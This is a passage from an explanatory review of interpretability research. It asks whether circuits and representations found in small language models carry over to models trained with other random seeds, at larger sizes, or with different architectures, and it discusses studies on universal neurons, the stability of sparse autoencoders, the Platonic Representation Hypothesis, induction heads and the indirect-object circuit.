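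The results also depend on the search method. Most of them come from a method that averages gradients over several points between the original prompt and the altered one. With an approximation that needs less compute, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 even on the variant they came from. If a circuit doesn't work on its own prompts, its failure on others isn't evidence about whether the mechanisms differ.

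A high score also can't show that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal parts and got a single circuit from Llama that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuit found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit consisted mostly of connections from these two circuits.

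### Different circuits, same mechanism

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the same first five words again. The model had to produce the target next, a task suited to induction heads. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times for each model in each condition, for a total of 75 circuits.

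Their method, called ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time. It leaves a connection out if the circuit's predictions then stay close enough to the full model's:

KL(full model's predictions ‖ circuit's predictions without the connection) < τ

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A larger τ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

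In the largest model, the circuits for rare and common words differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches in the same frequency band. The average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Repeated searches can find different circuits when two routes through a network carry the same information. The model can do without either route but not both, and small differences in the prompts can decide which one ACDC removes.

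To check whether the differences mattered, they took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. They then compared how much this improved accuracy on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

A value of 1 means the supposedly specialised connections help every band equally. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement.

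The method can detect differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue at the start. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and transfer efficiency in those models fell to about −0.06.

Changing τ by one setting made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller but changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. The method of ablation made more difference. When the researchers replaced missing activations with ones from an altered prompt, each band's own connections gave it a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. With zeros, this advantage disappeared, but the three largest models also lost nearly all their ability to do the task. With average activations, the advantage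 was no longer significant, though it was actually larger in those three models. Any specialisation by word frequency is therefore probably small, but these results don't show that there is none.

Researchers also choose what to leave intact when testing a circuit. Many studies keep every output of any component in the circuit, while a stricter test keeps only the selected connections. For the core shared by all bands in the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test than under the stricter one. The looser test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete and hide how different two circuits are.

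The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a copying task and found one mechanism, and Rai and colleagues' copying circuits also transferred in every pair. The failures to transfer came from changes to the form of a task.

Their scores are not directly comparable, however. Rai and colleagues measured how far the right answer scored above a particular wrong one, while Bayat Makou and colleagues required it to beat every other token in the vocabulary. By this stricter standard, the gradient-averaging method did badly on Pythia. In the largest model, its circuits got 2 per cent of the copying prompts right, compared with 88 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size.

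### What two code models have in common

Both studies tested whether mechanisms were the same by running a circuit on new prompts inside the model it came from. Nobody can run a story model's circuit inside a frontier system this way because the two models' components don't correspond, so comparing them requires a measurement that means the same thing in both.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which write computer code and have about seven billion parameters each. The study covered 58 constructs from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust. For each construct, Wilam generated 50 prompts that used it, such as loops over different kinds of data, and 50 in which its keyword appeared only in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a name. If A is the set of neurons active on all the prompts that used the construct, and B is the set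 active on all the prompts with only the keyword, then

concept fraction = (number of neurons in A but not in B) / (number of neurons in A)

If 100 neurons respond to every import statement and 30 of them don't respond to the bare word "import", the fraction is 0.3.

Constructs with high fractions in one model largely had high fractions in the other. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, which still leaves more than half of the variation in one model's ranking unexplained by the other's. The fractions peaked much later in Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28) than in DeepSeek (layers 6 and 7 of 32), even as a share of total depth. The circuits also grew differently. For six Python constructs, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons in Qwen jumped at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

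Wilam concludes that the content of representations is universal and their organisation is not. If so, a list of constructs with their own neurons is a reasonable starting point for studying another model, but a probe or patch aimed at a particular layer is not. The study compared only two models, however, so it can't show whether the architecture, the training data or chance explains the differences. Even the content did not match completely. Nine keywords from Rust's type system shared many neurons in Qwen, but Wilam detected no such group in DeepSeek.

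All of these results depend on what counts as an active neuron. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was at least 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.001 the circuits included practically everything, and at 0.1 hardly any neurons were specific to a construct. A fixed cutoff is risky when comparing models, because one model may produce larger activations than another, or produce them in different layers. This could partly explain the difference in location. Treating the most active 5 per cent of neurons in each layer as active would be a useful check.

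Wilam also trained simple classifiers to tell from Qwen's activations whether a prompt used a construct or only contained its keyword. The classifiers were at least 97.6 per cent accurate at every layer, so the information is available throughout the network. The peak at layers 17 to 19 shows only where the most strongly active neurons are most specific to the construct.

Ablation provided some evidence that these neurons matter, but only for Python in Qwen. Removing them had a clear selective effect on "import", "try", "while" and "assert", and a marginal one on two other constructs. For "break", removing the same number of random neurons had a larger effect. None of these measurements identifies an algorithm, so two models could have the same number of neurons for "import" and still use them differently.

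## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same mechanism

Separately trained models should be most likely to arrive at the same mechanism when they have the same architecture and training text and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and often the order of the text. If a mechanism varies even between such models, finding it in one story model is evidence about that training run but little evidence about any other model.

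### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five training runs of GPT-2 in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They ran the models on 100 million tokens and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. Because neuron numbering is arbitrary, they compared every neuron in the first model with every neuron in each of the others and kept the highest correlation.

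With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model. The mixture carries about the same information as before, but that information no longer lines up with individual neurons. The score for neuron i is its average advantage over this baseline:

excess(i) = average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

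A neuron whose best real match is 0.8 and whose best mixed match is 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they don't claim a principled basis for that cutoff. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, just over 1 per cent. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all the other runs, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

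Most of the universal neurons have functions that are easy to describe. Many respond to one word or piece of a word. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each have a neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, or to medical text. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. A few change how confident the model is while mostly preserving the ranking of its predictions.

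The figure of 1 to 5 per cent may be low because it counts matching neurons rather than matching features. If networks store features as overlapping directions, two models could have exactly the same features and spread them over their neurons differently. The figure shows that individual neurons seldom play the same role in separately trained models, but it doesn't show whether the models compute the same things.

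### One algorithm with different ingredients

In a small enough problem, researchers can compare whole algorithms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examines networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both.

Mathematicians can turn shuffles into matrices in such a way that multiplying the matrices combines the shuffles:

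ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

They call the rule ρ a representation, which here has nothing to do with how a model encodes its input. The most obvious one is a 5 × 5 table that records where each card goes. The proposed algorithm multiplies the matrices for a and b, then scores every possible answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the 5 × 5 tables, the score is the number of cards that end up back where they started. The right answer returns all five cards to their places. Any wrong answer leaves at least two cards out of place and scores 3 or less.

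The group has several representations that would work, and the seed affected which ones a network learned and how many. Networks commonly learned larger representations than expected, since 4 × 4 matrices are enough to tell all the shuffles apart. They generally learned smaller representations before larger ones. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs did, despite having more parameters.

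So the networks share a family of solutions, and the random seed determines which members of it each network learns. A finding that one network multiplies matrices and checks what is left over would hold for the next network too, but a finding about which matrices it uses might not. Even the family can vary, since researchers have found two different algorithms for the related task of modular addition. Group theory also lists every representation a network could use for these tasks, but nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does. That makes it much harder to tell whether two circuits in a language model are variants of one solution or different solutions.

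### When the measuring tool varies too

Comparing sparse autoencoder features should be fairer than comparing neurons, because researchers use autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. But an autoencoder is also a trained network with its own random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' random seed. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both for the direction that detects the feature and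 for the direction that writes it back.

By this test the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30 per cent. Many of the unshared features looked meaningful, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap and larger autoencoders reduced it. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design shared more features across seeds than those with the newer TopK design.

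The language model never changed, so none of this variation comes from it. If autoencoders for two different models shared 40 per cent of their features, the models might not differ at all. To separate the two sources of variation, a researcher could train several autoencoders on each model and check whether agreement between models is lower than agreement within one. The researcher would also have to match features by which texts activate them, because each model has its own coordinates and a cosine between directions from different models is meaningless.

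In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on different language models have similar feature spaces. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because two sets of features can describe the same space without having any features in common. In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets cover the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

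Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the autoencoders were smaller and the test was looser. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

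The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, contributed little to the model's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active, and removing the stable features still did far more damage. The unstable features mostly responded to input such as word fragments and punctuation. Together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in each autoencoder. This is limited evidence that the autoencoders agree, because the region has an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the whole space, and any two regions that large must overlap. The effect on predictions is more useful for deciding what to look for in a second language model. A circuit built from features that reappear across autoencoder seeds is a reasonable candidate, but one built from features that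 appeared only once probably isn't.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for convergence on a much larger scale, with networks that have different objectives, different data and even different kinds of input approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

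To compare a vision model with a language model, they took about a thousand images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to one model and the captions to the other. For each item i, they found the k items nearest to it in each model and measured the overlap:

s = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Here N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two sets of neighbours, n is the number of items, and k was 10. If three of the ten images closest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten closest to that picture's caption, the item scores 0.3. The models' coordinates don't have to match, so the measure works for models of any size.

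Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more alike than those that did badly. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and larger models have a stronger bias towards simple ones. They also give an idealised case in which convergence is exact. Some models learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that don't, and under suitable assumptions such a model ends up with vectors f that satisfy

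f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and words both capture the same events completely, this quantity is the same for both, and so are the similarities that the two models learn. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument holds approximately at best.

If the hypothesis is true, it counts against transfer from story models to frontier systems, because story models are small and specialised in children's stories. Huh and colleagues write that a model with a million parameters might well detect a dog quite differently from one with a billion. They also limit their argument to systems that have to do well on many tasks, because a specialised system can rely on shortcuts.

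### The dispute over what converges

Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For example, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, gives unrelated representations higher scores when the models are wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by coincidence.

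Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and recomputing the best match many times. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − t) / (1 − t))

where t is a threshold that about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. Before calibration, CKA's correlation with the language models' ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. For nearest neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

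*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether vision and language models even represent data in similar ways. In a collection of a thousand images, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap held steady if they increased the number of neighbours in proportion, so the models seem to agree on broad categories and little else. The link between a model's language ability and its agreement with vision models also levelled off for recent models.

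However, two models that both processed images, or both processed text, still agreed in the larger collections. Story models and frontier systems both work with text, so Koepke and colleagues' main result casts less doubt on comparisons between them than on the Platonic hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two distinctions. Their nearest-neighbour test is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tries a global test that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rises with model ability, but the trend flattens when the lengths of the links must match as well.

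But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that such a network always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two networks shared, so the global test mostly repeated the local one. They also found a problem with the calibration, which in one family of language models changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of each model taken separately. At a fixed middle or final layer, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

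Shi and colleagues also explain how training runs can behave identically and still differ inside. Suppose a model computes its output by applying a matrix W to an internal vector h. For any invertible matrix V,

W·h = (W·V⁻¹)·(V·h)

so a second model could have V·h inside and W·V⁻¹ at the end, and give exactly the same outputs. More data can't favour one over the other, because they make the same predictions. In a simple linear network, Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure decides whether distances agree between runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, is enough to make them agree. Their experiments on networks outside the theory's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, so the proof is better read as showing what can go wrong than as a description of language models.

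*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to consider what representations do in a task. That would also bring the debate closer to mechanisms, since all of these scores measure where models place inputs in representation space, which doesn't determine what algorithm the models run on them.

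### Seeds that drift apart and partly return

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the outputs of separate runs through training. They used five runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and compared two runs' predictions using KL, the same measure as in ACDC:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = Σ p₁(w) log (p₁(w) / p₂(w))

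where p₁(w) and p₂(w) are the probabilities that the two runs give to the next token w. The result is zero if the runs agree completely.

For the first 16 training steps, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability. By step 256 the runs have become very similar, because they have learned little beyond how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they move sharply apart as each run starts to use the context differently, though all of them are getting better at predicting the text. After that they slowly become more similar again. The larger models do so faster, while the smallest hardly converge at all and end training about as far apart as they began.

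Models can share a mechanism even when their outputs differ. Trott found that previous-token heads form at around step 1,000 in every run of this family, in the middle of the period when the outputs are diverging. The outputs start to converge again at about the time the models get better at using earlier text, which is also when induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training, but so far the evidence is only that the heads form at about the same time as the outputs converge.

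Agreement between runs also depended on the kind of word. The runs ended up close on common words and function words such as "the" and "can", but further apart on rare words than when they started. Separately trained story models might therefore agree more, because they see few rare words.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a model closer in size to the story models. It had three million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. They trained it on varied text four times, each with a different random seed. For each head, they measured whether small changes to its weights that made the model worse overall also made a particular next token less likely. If so, the head supports that token. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head, which they reduced to a two-dimensional map.

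The seeds used different heads for induction, but their maps looked very similar. Beginnings of words, ends of words and repeated sequences each appeared in about the same part of the map every time. Wang and colleagues call this shared layout a universal body plan. In all four seeds, the heads of the induction circuit also stood out along the second-largest direction of variation in the data behind the maps, which is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance. But much of the similarity may come from what the runs had in common. One prominent part of the plan concerns strings of spaces, and Wang and colleagues attribute its importance partly to how their tokenizer handles them.

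### If better models converge more

If convergence increases with capability, the best models would resemble one another, while small models would differ from the best models and from each other. A single story model would then be among the worst guides to a frontier system.

The evidence that larger models converge more is mixed. Huh and colleagues' vision models support it, and so do the smallest Pythia models, whose outputs diverged and never reconverged. But GPT-2 small had more than three times the share of universal neurons that GPT-2 medium had, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders trained on smaller models. Neither result is strong evidence that small models converge more. Pythia 160M is about as small as GPT-2 small and had no more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, so something other than size must be involved. The autoencoder result may reflect only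 how autoencoders behave, not how similar the underlying models are.

The Pythia result may not apply to story models either. A 14-million-parameter model is far too small to learn everything in a broad mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, and different runs may fail to learn different things. Simple stories contain less to learn. If the mismatch between model size and text causes the runs to diverge, story models of the same size could agree with one another quite well. Measuring the divergence between several seeds of a TinyStories model would show whether they do.

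Retraining would also show whether a particular circuit depends on the seed, and story models need little enough compute to be retrained many times. If a fraction p of all runs develop the circuit, the chance that n runs all develop it is pⁿ. With p = 0.55 and n = 5, that is about 5 per cent, so five successes in a row are barely compatible with a circuit that nearly half of all runs lack. To be equally confident that at least 95 per cent of runs have it, a researcher would need 59 successes in a row.

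Even 59 successes would not show that a larger model uses the same mechanism. Small models may share a mechanism because they are all too small to implement a better one. For example, in the smallest Pythia model, the heads that help distinguish the senses of "lamb" seem to rely on word position, and every model of that size might use the same shortcut, regardless of seed.

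## Whether mechanisms persist in larger models and other architectures

Researchers have followed very few circuits across a wide range of model sizes, which limits the evidence on whether circuits persist and how much of a model's behavior they explain. Apart from the induction head, the best-studied circuit is the one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

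### The indirect-object circuit

Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. It finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and copies the other one. Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the corresponding circuit in the Pythia models, where it has three stages.

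1. *Detecting the repeat.* At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads also respond to the repetition. Both leave a signal in the residual stream that this name has occurred before.
2. *Ruling the name out.* S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this signal to the last word, "to". The signal includes both the identity of the repeated name and its position.
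3. *Copying the other name.* Name-mover heads attend from "to" to the names earlier in the sentence. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier in the text and that the model already predicts strongly. They occur in both Pythia and GPT-2 small but have opposite effects on the task. In Pythia they mainly lower the logit of "John", the wrong name, which helps the model, while in GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct name, which makes the model perform worse.

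### Four tasks in the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues measured the behaviour of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. They used the indirect-object task and three others. In the greater-than task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the gendered-pronoun task, it should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In the agreement task, it should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

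On each task, all the models except the smallest ended up performing about equally well, and they learned at similar points in training. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. The two largest models learned the indirect-object task about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter one.

The heads behind these abilities also formed at similar times. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after two billion tokens. Name movers appeared between two and eight billion tokens, while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, help with the greater-than task. They formed at about the same time as induction heads.

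Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role late in training, just as another head began performing it. The model's performance stayed stable despite these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage of the indirect-object circuit depended on the expected heads:

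share of a stage = effect of removing the expected heads / effect of removing every head that could supply that stage

Suppose Mary's lead over John falls by 2 logits when every earlier head's influence on the name movers is removed, and by 1.2 when only the S-inhibition heads' influence is removed. The S-inhibition heads' share is then 60 per cent. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share was generally above 50 per cent. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the final stage. None of the shares shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed, even when heads swapped roles.

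This is good evidence that one algorithm persists while the number of parameters grows about eighteenfold. But with a share of 50 or 60 per cent, other heads could still contribute a lot. The 160-million-parameter model also had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although other models did. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A larger circuit could be the same algorithm with more heads at each stage, or include steps that the small model lacks.

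Tigges and colleagues chose easy tasks that small models can do, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. They also tracked the algorithm over training for only one of the four tasks. All the models belonged to one family and were trained on the same text, which could explain the similar timing. If models learn the most common skills first, as Tigges and colleagues suggest, models of different sizes trained on the same text will learn the same skills at about the same time.

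The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the indirect-object task, even though it is twice the size of the largest story models. Training on simpler text might make the task easier to learn, but a researcher should check that a story model can do the task before looking for the circuit in that model.

### Induction heads at every size

Induction heads have been found across a wider range of model sizes than the indirect-object circuit has. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. The heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the same period in which the models became much better at using earlier text.

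They measured this ability by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with that on the 50th. After the change, the loss was about 0.4 lower on the 500th token, whatever the model's size. Since the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, a gap of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average.

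Olsson and colleagues leaned towards the view that induction heads account for the same share of in-context learning at every model size, but they also gave a reason for doubt. Larger models already predict the 50th token better, and lowering an already low loss by another 0.4 is probably harder, so other mechanisms could be contributing.

Heads that meet the definition of an induction head can use different algorithms. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came next last time and raise that token's logit. In the usual version, given the text "Mia Fox ran. Mia", a previous-token head first makes the key at "Fox" encode "Mia", and the induction head at the second "Mia" matches that key. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second version that uses positions. An earlier head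 attends from the second "Mia" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this to 2 and attends to the token there, "Fox".

The second version is possible in GPT-2 because that model adds information about position to the residual stream. The other models that Olsson and colleagues studied do not, so they cannot use it. A change of architecture can therefore alter how a network produces the head's behaviour without altering the behaviour itself. Finding induction heads in a frontier system would not show that they use the two-head circuit from small models.

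### A mechanism that remains but matters less

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. For example, a prompt might give the pairs "hot: cold" and "big: small" and then "tall:", where the right answer is "short". Plain induction can't find this answer because it looks up what followed a word earlier in the prompt, and "tall" has not appeared before.

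In 2023, two groups of researchers found attention heads whose outputs add up to a function vector, which encodes a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average:

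score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, averaged output) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

A head with a high score carries enough information about the task to make up for some of what the shuffling destroyed.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score included none of the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing "induction heads" could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

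Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt performance no more than removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. The gap widened as the models grew.

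On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Even on the loss measure, though, the difference between the two effects shrank as the models grew.

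Induction heads thus persist in larger models but explain less there. Someone who found them in a small model would be right to expect them in a model with seven billion parameters, but largely wrong to use them to explain how the larger model learns a task from examples.

If a top function-vector head also does induction, sparing it leaves that induction in place. The experiment therefore shows that heads which mostly do induction contribute little to few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't rule out that induction still matters in heads that do both.

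Induction heads may also develop into function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started out as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also suggest that function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as they acquire other functions. However, removing function-vector heads without notable induction scores still considerably damaged performance, which is evidence against this second explanation.

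At Pythia's batch size, 16,000 steps is about 34 billion tokens, far more than a story model is trained on. If the timing were similar for other text, a story model would finish training long before function-vector heads appeared. Children's stories also contain few lists of worked examples, so training on them may do little to produce such heads.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest model in any of these size comparisons had 13 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter A, B, C or D.

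They first measured how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When they copied these 45 components' activations from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most interesting of the 45 were the correct-letter heads. Earlier heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and move information about it there. The correct-letter heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

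Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads attended to the answer letters themselves. This rules out a method that someone who knew only about induction heads might have predicted. In that method, the model would copy each letter onto the answer text that follows it, much as an induction head uses information from the token before, then attend to the right text and read off the letter. Each letter comes before its answer text, and attention heads in this kind of model can't move information backwards, so the letter's position can't hold information about that text.

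Circuit analysis therefore worked at this size, but it gave only a partial explanation. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without any loss of performance. These dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. When random capital letters replaced A to D, however, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss, so some of what the heads used was specific to the usual letters.

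This study can't test whether a small model's circuit persists in a larger one, because the smaller models in the family could not do the task. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 per cent, barely better than guessing. The smaller model scored 32 per cent when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it could identify some correct answers that it could not match to a letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it lacked this ability because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently difficult. If so, a small model trained on enough such questions might form a comparable circuit, but training only on children's stories would give it no examples from which to learn one.

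### Three models with different architectures

Tigges and colleagues varied model size within one family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three families at roughly the same size. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Its design and training text are otherwise similar to OLMo's.

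Xu tested four tasks: indirect-object, greater-than, successor and binding. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence such as a list of months. In the binding task, it reads where two people live and must name one person's city. For each task, Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The table lists the heads that mattered most in each model and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed them.

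| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1, but with a smaller lead for valid years | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
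| Binding | Heads attending to the city, after excluding those that mainly attend to the first token, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

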